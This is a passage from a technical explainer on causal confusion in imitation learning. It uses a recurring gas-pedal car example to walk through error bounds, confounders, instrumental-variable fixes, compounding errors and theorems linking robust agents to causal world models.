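Here J is the expected total cost, T is the number of steps, and *e* is the clone's error rate on the expert's recordings. As before, *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the clone visits a situation to how often the expert does. The older bound of T²e still applies, so the new bound improves on it only when C·u is less than T.

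The stopped car shows how large C can be. In the earlier example, a clone that never restarts is wrong only at the 60 readings out of 36,000 when the driver is about to set off, so *e* is 1/600. But once the clone has stopped and the road has cleared, it stays in that situation, so C approaches 600 on a long drive. C·e is then about 1, which allows an error at almost every step.

Their remedy, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), uses a simulator to correct for this mismatch. Its simplest version works as follows:

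1. Run the clone in the simulator and save the situations it reaches.
2. For each moment in the expert's recordings, estimate how many times as often the clone visits that situation as the expert does.
3. Use these ratios as weights when measuring the clone's errors on the recordings.
4. Train a new clone on the weighted data from all rounds so far, and return to step 1.

For the stuck car, the 60 readings would get weights of nearly 600. The weighted error of never restarting would rise from 0.17% to almost 100%, so the next clone would have to fit those readings. The guarantee for this version is

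J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T·u·(e + γ)

where *e* is now the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. The factor C has disappeared, and the expert doesn't have to answer any questions. The evidence for the method is mainly theoretical, because plain cloning already did so well on the benchmarks that there was little room to improve on it. It also can't create missing examples. If every recording of the gas-pedal car comes from a flat road, there is no downhill moment to give more weight to.

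### What the causal reading adds

The best reply to Spencer and colleagues is that "covariate shift" describes what went wrong but doesn't let an engineer predict which rule will keep working. Both rules for the gas pedal have zero error on the flat-road recordings, so the engineer can't use held-out error to choose between them. To know which one will work on a hill, the engineer needs to know what the driver responds to.

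Their argument also depends heavily on the condition that recordings cover every situation. Speed gain can be separated from desired speed only if the recordings include moments when something other than the driver's pedal changed the car's speed. A hill does this, as would a researcher who pushed the car, and in causal terms both are interventions. Varied data can therefore fix the clone because it contains the results of interventions, even if nobody planned them.

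Spencer and colleagues accept that an unobserved confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. Whether the fault is causal or statistical therefore depends on whether the clone can observe the causes of the expert's actions. Three versions of the gas-pedal car illustrate this.

### Three versions of the gas-pedal car

Suppose the clone sets the pedal to a weighted sum of two inputs:

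a = w₁ × (v* − v) + w₂ × (speed gained since the last reading)

The driver's rule has w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0. The rule that relies on acceleration has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.9.

In the first version, the clone can see the desired speed v*, and the recordings include hills. On the flat road, the gap v* − v is always 19 times the speed gain, so the weights fit if

19w₁ + w₂ = 1.9

At the first reading on the downhill stretch, the gap was −0.01 m/s, the gain was 0.01 m/s and the driver's pedal was at −0.001. Fitting this reading as well requires

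w₁ − w₂ = 0.1

Adding the two equations gives 20w₁ = 2, so w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0. A single reading on a hill is enough to identify the driver's rule without causal analysis, as Spencer and colleagues would predict.

This depends on the clone estimating v* accurately. Suppose its estimate from the scene is typically off by 0.5 m/s. The driver's rule then misses the recorded pedal position by about 0.05. The acceleration rule is exact on flat road and misses by 0.02 on a 1% slope, so it has the lower held-out error even if every recording comes from that slope. The driver's rule would have the lower error only if the slope were steeper than 2.5%.

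In the second version, the clone receives the exact value of v*, but all the recordings come from the flat road. Only the first equation applies, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy it, including 0.05 and 0.95. More flat-road recordings would repeat the same equation. There is no hidden confounder, and the clone could represent the driver's rule, but training on these recordings can't distinguish that rule from the other solutions.

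The T·C·u·e bound doesn't cover this failure, because it compares the clone and the expert in the same environment. On the flat road, the clone drives exactly like the driver, so its error is zero. The clone fails when the road or the car changes. Either recordings from hilly roads or knowledge of what drivers respond to would distinguish between the policies that fit the flat-road recordings equally well. Knowing that the pedal causes acceleration wouldn't be enough, since a driver might respond to acceleration too.

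In the third version, v* differs between drivers and roads, and the clone sees only the speed and the speed gain. At 24 m/s, one driver may want to do 25 m/s and another 20 m/s, so the gap can't be worked out from the speed alone. But on a flat road, 1.9 times the speed gain still predicts every driver's pedal exactly, and it is now the only linear rule that does. In effect, the clone estimates the gap as 19 times the speed gain and then applies the driver's own rule, which is 0.1 times the gap. The estimate is correct only if a person who knew v* produced the speed gain.

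More recordings don't remove this reliance, and a little variety barely reduces it. Suppose the typical gap is 1 m/s, and gusts of wind typically change the speed by 0.01 m/s between readings. If desired speeds vary so widely that the current speed says almost nothing about the gap, the best weight on the speed gain is

(0.095 × 0.05 × 1² − 0.1 × 0.01²) / (0.05² × 1² + 0.01²) = 1.82

The top line measures how the pedal and the speed gain vary together, and the bottom line how much the gain varies. Unlimited recordings of this kind would only make the figure of 1.82 more precise. The weight would fall to zero only if the gusts changed the speed by about 0.22 m/s between readings, an acceleration of more than 2 m/s².

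If something outside the car sets the speed gain, the driver presses the pedal less, by 0.1 for every extra metre per second. The weight is +1.82 in the recordings but −0.1 under do(speed gain). This version fails Spencer and colleagues' test, and the confounder is the hidden desired speed.

Most of the cases in the table are closer to the first two versions. The pedestrian was visible to the clone in the brake-light example, and the robot's earlier frames showed its repetitions. The stopped car is a mixed case, because its camera showed the traffic lights but the expert program also had access to the positions of objects hidden from the camera. The clone that treats its own choices as evidence belongs with the third version.

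### When imitation is possible at all

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) ask in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* when a clone can match an expert who has different information. They call the expert's performance imitable if, in every system with a given causal graph, the recordings determine a policy that matches it. If the clone sees everything that influenced the expert's action, copying how often the expert takes each action in each situation is enough. Spencer and colleagues cite this result to support their position.

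If the clone sees less than the expert, it can still match the expert when some set of its inputs blocks every "back-door" path between the action and the outcome. These paths are the connections that remain after the arrows leading out of the action are removed from the graph, so they come from something other than the action's effects. The clone can then match the expert by copying how often the expert takes each action given those inputs. If no set of inputs blocks every such path, the graph no longer guarantees that a match is possible, but the particular probabilities in the recordings sometimes still allow one.

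Their example uses drone recordings of highway traffic, which show the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights. In a numerical version, the traffic situation and the tail light can each be 0 or 1. The right action is to accelerate only when the two are equal, and the driver always acts correctly. The light is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either traffic situation, so the recorded drivers accelerate half the time in each. The clone copies that proportion perfectly but is right only half the time. Its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 1 for the driver.

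This failure occurs in a single decision, so it needs no feedback loop. It would disappear if the light influenced the driver but did not affect whether accelerating was right. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the theory to tasks with many decisions and gives a necessary and sufficient condition.

The theory can also favour including the previous action, even though doing so did much harm in other cases. *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* (Ruan and Di, 2022) models highway drivers who take their own last action into account. In a numerical example, a clone that sees only the current situation can't match the driver, but one that also sees the previous situation and action can do so from the second step onward. Leaving out the past is therefore safe only if the expert's decisions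 don't depend on it in ways that matter. Ruan and Di train their clone by letting it act and comparing its behaviour with the driver's, which also exposes it to its own mistakes.

### Noise that affects several actions

Some hidden influences are unknown even to the expert. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person trying to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind, which is a real confounder. They agree with Spencer and colleagues that the 2019 experiments had none, although the two papers share two authors.

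A small calculation shows why. Let *s* be the quadcopter's distance from its intended line. At each step the pilot tries to correct half of this distance, and each gust *u* affects two successive movements:

aₜ = −0.5sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ

The gust uₜ₋₁ helped push the quadcopter to where it is now and is still pushing it the same way. In the recordings, being too far left therefore goes with extra movement to the left, and the pilot seems to correct less than they really do. If each gust has a variance of 1, the position has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the gust that is still acting. Ordinary regression therefore estimates the pilot's weight of −0.5 as −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25. More recordings don't remove this error. If a clone uses the estimated weight in the same wind, its position has a variance of 8, twice the pilot's.

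Swamy and colleagues correct the error with an instrument, a variable that influences the input but is independent of the hidden noise. The previous position qualifies because the gust uₜ₋₁ hadn't yet acted when the quadcopter was there. Dividing the covariance of the present action and the previous position by the covariance of the two positions gives −1.5/3 = −0.5, the pilot's true rule.

The method has two versions for neural networks. The first trains a policy by ordinary behavioral cloning, uses a simulator to generate new positions with fresh noise, and trains a second policy on those positions and the recorded actions. The other needs no simulator and trains the policy against another network, which uses the previous state to predict how far the policy's action will be from the recorded one.

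On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant, both versions clearly beat plain cloning and came close to the expert when they had enough data. But the experiments used exactly the kind of noise the methods assume. If the wind lasted longer, the instrument would have to come from further back in time, where it predicts the present position less well, and the guarantee would weaken.

### Context that only the expert sees

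*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses one framework for influences hidden from the imitator, whether or not the expert can see them. It treats the wind problem as the special case in which the expert sees none of them. An expert who does see a hidden influence acts on it, as the drivers who heard the forecast of ice did.

A clone may be able to work out such a context over time. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. If all the surrounding cars slow down, the clone could reasonably conclude that it should too.

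In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied when this works, using the five-armed gambling machine of Ortega and colleagues. They varied how often the expert chose the wrong arm and how often the feedback was wrong, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each setting. An imitator that treated its own pulls as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. An imitator that treated its own pulls as if the expert had made them either matched the expert or failed, with a sharp boundary between the two outcomes. When it failed, it kept repeating its first random choice and was right in only about one trial in five.

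With the earlier numbers, each pull changes the odds by a factor of 6 and each result by a factor of only 3, so a wrong guess can grow stronger. If the feedback were right 90% of the time instead of 75%, each result would change the odds by a factor of 9, and the results would eventually correct the wrong guess. The boundary is where the two factors are equal, which for this expert means feedback that is right six times out of seven.

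Swamy and colleagues also tested a simulated runner that had to reach a target speed known only to the expert. The clone was told whether it was running too fast or too slowly, a setup close to that of the third gas-pedal car. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made behaviour cloning worse on average but didn't harm DAgger. The researchers prove that methods trained on the learner's own runs can match the expert's long-run average performance if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable. Their guarantee for plain cloning is weaker because it adds up every error, including the unavoidable ones at the start.

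### Imperfect measurements

A cause is often only partly visible. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies clones that receive a noisy measurement of something the expert knew. For example, a driver can feel how well the tires grip the road, while the clone has only a wheel-slip sensor. Including the measurement usually helps if nothing changes between training and use, but if the sensor or the environment changes, plain cloning can be systematically wrong no matter how much data it has.

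They propose a different target, which is the action the expert would most often take if something outside set the visible state to *s*:

p(a | do(s)) = Σᵤ p(a | s, u) · p(u)

Here *u* is the hidden context, and each of its values is weighted by how common it is overall, just as rain kept its ordinary weight in the wiper example. Bo and Ghassami show that this quantity can be recovered from recordings without observing *u* directly, if the noisy measurement and the previous state both carry enough information about *u*.

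One test of the method used real intensive-care records of vital signs, with blood lactate as the hidden context. A program generated the treatment decisions. When the measurement error changed between training and testing, the clone that used the noisy measurement became much less accurate, while the new method remained stable. The test compared single decisions with the expert's, so it doesn't show what would happen if the policy's treatments affected the patient's next readings.

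The target also has a drawback, because it ignores the information the measurement provides about the present case. In the third gas-pedal car, the corresponding rule would have a weight of −0.1 on the speed gain. It would resist a push from a slope or a gust, but it still wouldn't have any information about how fast the driver wanted to go.

### When cloning errors compound

Newer theory supports Spencer and colleagues about the easy regime, at least for discrete actions. Foster and colleagues analyse cloning with the log loss, which penalises a policy by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and is one of the candidate policies, then with probability 1 − δ

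J(clone) − J(expert) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is again the expected cost, R is the largest possible total cost of a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and *n* is the number of recorded runs. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 recordings of 100 steps each, a cost of at most 1 per step and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.85 lost steps. Doubling the length of the task doubles the limit, whereas it quadruples the older T²e bound for a fixed error rate.

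The proof works with whole runs. The clone's run and the expert's are identical until the clone first departs from the expert, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever is in control. The clone may lose everything after its first error, but the log loss limits the chance that any error occurs during a run. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert can improve on this in general.

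The result depends on the candidate policies sharing parameters across time steps, as neural networks normally do. The quadratic growth could return if each step had its own policy, and it can also return when the expert acts partly at random. The result gives little information about a network that can't represent the expert, or about a clone that encounters hills that weren't in its recordings.

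Continuous actions, such as pedal positions, create another problem because a clone will almost never match them exactly. In a simple example from Simchowitz and colleagues, *n* samples are enough to learn a function to within about 1/*n*, but the chance of predicting its value exactly remains zero. Guarantees based on exact agreement, including the one by Foster and colleagues, give no useful bound in such cases.

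The small differences that remain can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on some tasks, a smooth, deterministic clone run for T steps has an error at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the recordings, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130. This holds for any method that learns only from recordings, even if it also knows the costs. The systems in the proof are stable both when left alone and when the expert controls them. More complex policies, including ones that commit to several actions at once, can avoid this lower bound. If the system may be unstable, no type of policy avoids exponential growth in general.

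In these tasks, the clone can observe every variable that influences the expert, but it doesn't know how the system responds to actions. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner with this knowledge could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, and errors would not compound in this way. This knowledge is causal, although it concerns the effects of actions instead of the expert's reasons for them. Data can replace it if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Plain behaviour cloning is then enough to limit the growth of errors.

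## What knowledge or data stops the loop

For a cloned driver, causal knowledge could be about which inputs influence the expert's action, which observations are effects of the clone's own actions, or what the pedal does and is for. Each kind prevents a different failure in the gas-pedal car.

### Three kinds of causal knowledge

If the engineers know that the driver responds only to the gap between the desired and actual speed, they can fix the weight on the speed gain at zero. The flat-road recordings then give 19w₁ = 1.9, so w₁ = 0.1. The clone now follows the driver's rule, and the loop disappears. But the clone also has the rule's limits. If the engine lost half its power, the car would close 2.5% of the gap per reading instead of 5%, and the clone wouldn't press any harder to make up for it. Knowing the right inputs also doesn't help if the clone can't observe one of them, and it doesn't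 stop small errors from adding up over a long task.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) measured how much those errors matter for simulated robots that walk through mazes. The expert sees which way the robot is facing. The clone doesn't, but it has a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. In the recordings, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns. When the wind changes, a clone that relies on the compass turns into walls. Clones that used every input almost never reached the goal.

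On long tasks, the right inputs were necessary but not sufficient. Tagor and colleagues used the causal graph to exclude the compass, then cloned the expert from the remaining inputs. The clone achieved 88.9% of the expert's performance in a medium maze, which takes about 300 steps, and 71.2% in a large maze, which takes about 700. With a humanoid robot, which needed over 1,000 steps, it achieved 30.8%, although a humanoid is also harder to control than the four-legged robot in the other two tests. In the large maze, the clone followed the expert's path at first and then drifted into places that the recordings didn't cover. Two methods that combined the same inputs with practice in the maze averaged 90% of the expert's success rate.

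A clone that can identify which observations are effects of its own actions can discount them. Suppose it subtracts the speed gain that its last press produced, then sets the pedal to 1.9 times the remainder. On the road that slopes down by one metre in a hundred, only gravity's 0.01 m/s remains, so the clone sets the pedal to 0.019 at every reading. The car accelerates at about 0.2 m/s², compared with 2 m/s² in the original loop, and after ten seconds it is going 27 m/s instead of 41 m/s. With the 10% stronger engine, the clone subtracts slightly too little, but the loop gain still falls from 1.045 to 0.095.

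This removes the feedback but doesn't give the clone a better policy. If a person makes the first press at 24 m/s and hands over control, the clone presses once more, attributes the next gain in speed to itself and releases the pedal, and the car stays at 24.1 m/s. A better clone would use the person's press to estimate the desired speed, remember that estimate, and not treat acceleration it caused as evidence. Ortega and colleagues made the same correction for the gambling machine.

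A program that has the equation for the pedal's effect, v(next) = v + k·a, and the goal of reaching v* doesn't need to copy the driver's rule. On the slope, it can calculate that a pedal position of −0.02 exactly cancels gravity and hold the car at 25 m/s, whereas the driver's rule lets the car settle 0.2 m/s too fast. If the engine loses half its power and the program detects the loss, it can press twice as hard. But the program still has to be given the desired speed, and that goal doesn't determine how the car should reach it. The fastest way from 24 to 25 m/s is to hold the pedal on the floor for two readings, while the driver takes about six seconds to close 95% of the gap. The recordings are still useful for learning how gently people like to accelerate.

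### Four remedies on the gas-pedal car

Most practical remedies change the clone's inputs or its data instead of giving it a causal model. The table shows how each would affect a clone that has learned the acceleration rule from flat-road recordings and receives the exact value of v* as an input.

| Remedy | Does the loop disappear if the remedy uses only the flat road? | And if it uses a road with a slope? | Must someone know what the driver responds to? |
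|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the speed gain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add recordings that start off target | Yes, if something other than the driver's pedal put the car there | Yes | No |
| Ask a person to label what the clone does | No | Yes | No |
| Try both rules on the road | No, they tie | Yes | No |

**Hiding the speed gain** leaves the gap as the only useful input, so training finds the driver's rule. ChauffeurNet used a version of this remedy, hiding the car's past path in half of the training examples. It takes little labour and puts nobody at risk, but the engineers also have to hide anything that reveals the speed gain indirectly, such as earlier speed readings or successive camera images, some of which may be useful for other purposes. If the clone has no access to v*, hiding the speed gain leaves it with almost no information about the gap. It would then hold the pedal near its average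 position on any road, which avoids the loop but doesn't control the speed.

Engineers who don't know what to hide can get partial knowledge in other ways. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that adding human gaze data improved OREO, a method that hides randomly chosen whole objects during training. Chen and colleagues argue that searching for the right mask is worthwhile when new demonstrations are expensive, because their search needed no new demonstrations, though it did need trial runs with a measure of success.

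**Recordings that start off target** don't always help. One that starts at 24 m/s is off target, but both rules fit it from the second reading onward. Suppose instead that cruise control holds the car at a steady 20 m/s until the driver takes over and aims for 25. At that moment the gap is 5 m/s and the speed gain is zero, so the driver's pedal is at 0.5 while the acceleration rule gives zero. This reading gives 5w₁ = 0.5, which identifies the driver's rule when combined with 19w₁ + w₂ = 1.9 from the flat road.

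One takeover is enough only if the clone has the exact value of v*. If its estimate is typically off by 0.5 m/s, the driver's rule has a mean squared error of 0.0025. The acceleration rule has a squared error of 0.25 at each takeover and zero at every other reading. Training therefore selects the driver's rule over the acceleration rule only if more than 1% of readings are takeovers, which is more than one every ten seconds. Collecting that many takes time, and doing so is safe when the car starts too slow on an empty road but less safe when it starts too fast behind another car.

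**Asking a person what they would do in the situations the clone reaches**, as in DAgger, doesn't distinguish the two rules on the flat road, because the clone drives there exactly as the person would. On the slope, the person's first answer identifies the driver's rule, just as a single recorded reading on a hill did.

The clone stays in control while the person answers, which is dangerous. After five seconds on the slope, the car is going 113 km/h where the driver wants 90, and the clone has the pedal at 0.35 when the person's answer would be −0.65. The person also has to give 50 answers for those five seconds, each a pedal position for a car that isn't responding to them. A simulator removes the danger, but the person still has to give every answer.

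**Trying both rules on the road** needs a score instead of an expert, as in the reward-based search that de Haan and colleagues used. Both rules earn the same score on the flat road with the usual engine, but their scores quickly diverge on the slope. A safety driver could end each trial if the car passed 26 m/s, which happens after 1.6 seconds under the acceleration rule and never under the driver's rule. The trial can therefore be fairly safe if someone knows in advance how to recognize failure. This is easy when the failure is excessive speed on an empty road, but much harder in traffic, where the first sign of failure may be a collision.

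The three remedies that need no explicit causal model all rely on a takeover or a slope to separate the speed gain from the gap. They protect the clone against the changes that happened to occur while the engineers were using them. A clone tested only on slopes, for example, might still fail when a sensor breaks.

### What an agent must know to survive many changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with a very wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. In one of the paper's examples, a medical program is trained on records in which people take painkillers when they feel ill. It is then used on a patient who takes painkillers every day on a doctor's orders. To interpret this patient correctly, the program has to take into account that illness led to the painkillers in the records,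 but something else did here.

The theorem measures performance by regret, which is the difference between the score of the best possible policy and the agent's own score. It considers changes called local interventions, which alter one variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the others. Setting a variable to a constant is one example, and adding 5 to it is another. The shifts also include random mixtures of these interventions. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, its choices determine a causal model in which each probability is wrong by at most γ(δ):

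|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

Here γ(0) = 0, and for small δ the error grows in proportion to δ. The model covers everything that influences the agent's score, including variables the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt make these main assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects its score.
- No single policy is best in every version of the environment.
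- The agent knows which shift has occurred. An agent that copes without this information needs at least as much knowledge.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the scoring rule and which variables exist, and these variables include all common causes.

The theorem also allows for rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but never the average score.

### How the proof works

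The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices. In the wiper example, rain slows the driver and the wipers have no effect. Suppose an agent guesses whether the driver will go slowly and scores 1 if it is right. It can't see the car or the weather, but it knows about any interventions.

1. Make it rain. The driver goes slowly with probability p = 0.8, so the agent guesses "slow".
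2. Mix this with an intervention that has the opposite best guess. With probability q it rains, and otherwise someone forces the car to go fast. "Slow" is now right with probability pq, and "fast" with probability 1 − pq.
3. Vary q to find where the agent changes its guess. The two guesses are equally good there, so pq = 1 − pq and p = 1/(2q). The agent switches at q = 0.625, which gives p = 0.8.
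4. Repeat this for other settings, changing one variable while fixing the rest. In dry weather the method gives a probability of 0.2 for "slow", so rain influences the driver. With the weather fixed, switching the wipers on or off makes no difference, so they don't.
5. Continue with the causes of rain. Anything that makes rain more likely also changes the best guess, so the same method can measure it.

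An agent that learned only correlations would score below the best possible. In the recordings, the driver went slowly in 74% of the moments when the wipers were on. Suppose someone switches the wipers on with probability 0.8 and otherwise forces the car to go fast. An agent relying on the 74% figure calculates a probability of 0.59 for "slow" and guesses it. But when someone switches the wipers on, the driver goes slowly only half the time, so "slow" is right with probability 0.4 and "fast" with probability 0.6. The agent's regret is the difference, 0.2.

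With a regret of up to 0.05, the agent could switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656 in the rain experiment. The estimate of p would then lie between 0.76 and 0.84. An influence that changed the probability by only 0.02 could be too small to detect with this margin of error, so the reconstructed graph may leave out weak arrows.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that an agent that survives one shift understands its cause. In the gas-pedal car, a clone that gives equal weight to the driver's rule and the acceleration rule settles 0.4 m/s too fast on the slope, an error most passengers would accept, but it is still wrong about what the driver responds to. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to know some of the causal model, but not all of it.

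The theorem also doesn't provide a way to train such an agent. If the training data are compatible with several causal models, as the flat-road recordings are, no method can reliably choose the right one without further assumptions. The theorem extends this limit to every kind of network and training method.

Driving violates the assumption that decisions don't affect the environment, since the pedal changes the speed. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version without this assumption. An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives a method for reconstructing the causal model when the direct effects of the agent's decision are already known. For the gas-pedal car, that means knowing in advance how the pedal changes the speed. The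 method could then recover other causal relations, such as how one road condition influences another.

A related theorem concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Here δ is a failure rate. If P is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, then the agent's choices determine P with an error of at most

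√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the limit on the error is 0.105 with 51 sub-goals and 0.033 with 501. So an agent that can carry out long plans must have learned what its actions do. An agent that pursues only immediate results needn't have learned this, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one may reveal nothing about the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. A clone that only keeps a car at the right speed doesn't pursue a wide range of long-term goals, so the theorem doesn't imply that it understands the pedal.

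Adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, if a warning light and an engine fault always appear together, the agent may only need to know what usually follows each action. But once someone replaces the bulb with a faulty one, the agent needs to know that the fault causes the light.

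Two papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result about goals to agents that don't see everything, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a world model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops the assumption that the agent knows which task or environment it faces. The agent has to work this out from experience, so its memory must contain the knowledge.

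### Cloning an expert who experiments

A clone doesn't need to know every causal relation in advance if it can learn how to discover them. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan et al., 2023) tests whether behaviour cloning can teach this. In its simplest environment, five variables, A to E, influence each other through a causal graph that changes in every episode. The expert first sets each variable in turn and observes the effects. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention.

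The researchers trained a network to predict the expert's actions. In every training episode, D had no influence on E, directly or indirectly. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the most important path to it. A clone that had learned a fixed list of the variables that affect E would fail. The trained network still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the optimal ones significantly more often than they matched those of four simpler strategies, including repeating the intervention that had given the highest value and relying on correlations.

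In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which ones. The expert experimented only on those five. The clone learned to do the same, even for combinations of variables it had never seen in training.

This seems to conflict with Ortega and colleagues' finding that an imitator can't always learn from recordings alone, but the two cases differ in how the expert gets its knowledge. In the prize and frog puzzle, the expert knows the answer before the recording starts, whereas here the expert finds it during the recording, through experiments that the clone can repeat. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the clone had to intervene when it was tested, not just watch.

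The same idea could work on the gas-pedal car if drivers tested the pedal before driving. Suppose a driver releases the pedal for one reading and then presses it to 0.1 for another. On the slope with the usual engine, the speed gains are 0.01 and 0.06 m/s. On the flat road with the stronger engine, they are 0 and 0.055 m/s. Dividing the difference between the two gains by 0.1 gives the engine's strength, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. The gain with the pedal released gives the slope's effect. A clone could learn both the test and how to adjust its driving afterwards. The small press is safe, but ordinary recordings contain few deliberate tests. The test also doesn't measure how fast the driver wants to go.

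Explanations can help when the recordings don't show which feature matters. In another experiment, an agent had to pick an object that differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the reward didn't show which feature counted. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only the shape. When the researchers later separated the three features, these agents mostly chose by shape, and agents trained on explanations about colour chose by colour. On the flat road, a driver's remark such as "we're below the limit" might similarly lead the learner to use the gap between the car's speed and the limit rather than the speed gain.

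Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of a similar task, in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. When the examples included explanations and reasoning, the model could also solve tasks in which a third feature mattered, which it couldn't do reliably without them.

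These experiments used a limited set of possible interventions and small causal graphs without feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with additional practice to be more robust than models that learn only from recordings.

### Whether scale cures causal confusion

By 2022, researchers were debating whether larger models and more data would be enough to remove causal confusion. Doubters pointed out that more varied data can still give the wrong answer when a cause is hidden. In the wiper example, it rains half the time in the original town, and the driver goes slowly 74% of the time when the wipers are on. In a drier town, where it rains a tenth of the time, the figure is 50%. A clone whose only input is the wipers, trained on equal numbers of recordings from both towns, will predict 68%, which is wrong for each town. Even unlimited recordings won't correct this unless the clone's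 input also shows which town it is in.

The more optimistic side replied that large networks often can tell them apart. A network with enough capacity might recognise the town from its buildings, or infer rain from reflections on the road. People also learn most of what they know about science by reading rather than by doing their own experiments, and a language model is trained on a great deal of text about causes and experiments. On this view, a model would learn both the correlations and the causal facts, and would need only a modest amount of practice to learn when to use each.

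The sceptics answered that some hidden causes leave no clues in the data, and that further training may only replace one false cue with another. They added that a model can describe a causal relation correctly without acting on it. Lampinen and colleagues supported the optimists on one important point by showing that recordings of other people's experiments contain causal information that a clone can use. They didn't show that a model will use this information when a simpler cue predicts the expert's actions equally well.

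Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount, at least for robots. Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations barely weakened their robot's shortcuts, whereas altering the training data to break them helped a great deal. Both that robot and the one that mistook elapsed time for progress were based on π0.5, whose training on large amounts of images and text prevented neither failure. But more data does sometimes help, as it did for Mark and colleagues' mug-swapping robot.

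The results for language models are similar. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, size alone didn't protect models from errors in their history, but models trained to reason with reinforcement learning were unaffected. This supports the view that practice can correct errors that remain after training on prediction alone, but doesn't prove it. Developers now train leading models both on enormous collections of text and on the models' own attempts at tasks, so the success of these models doesn't show how much scale alone would achieve.
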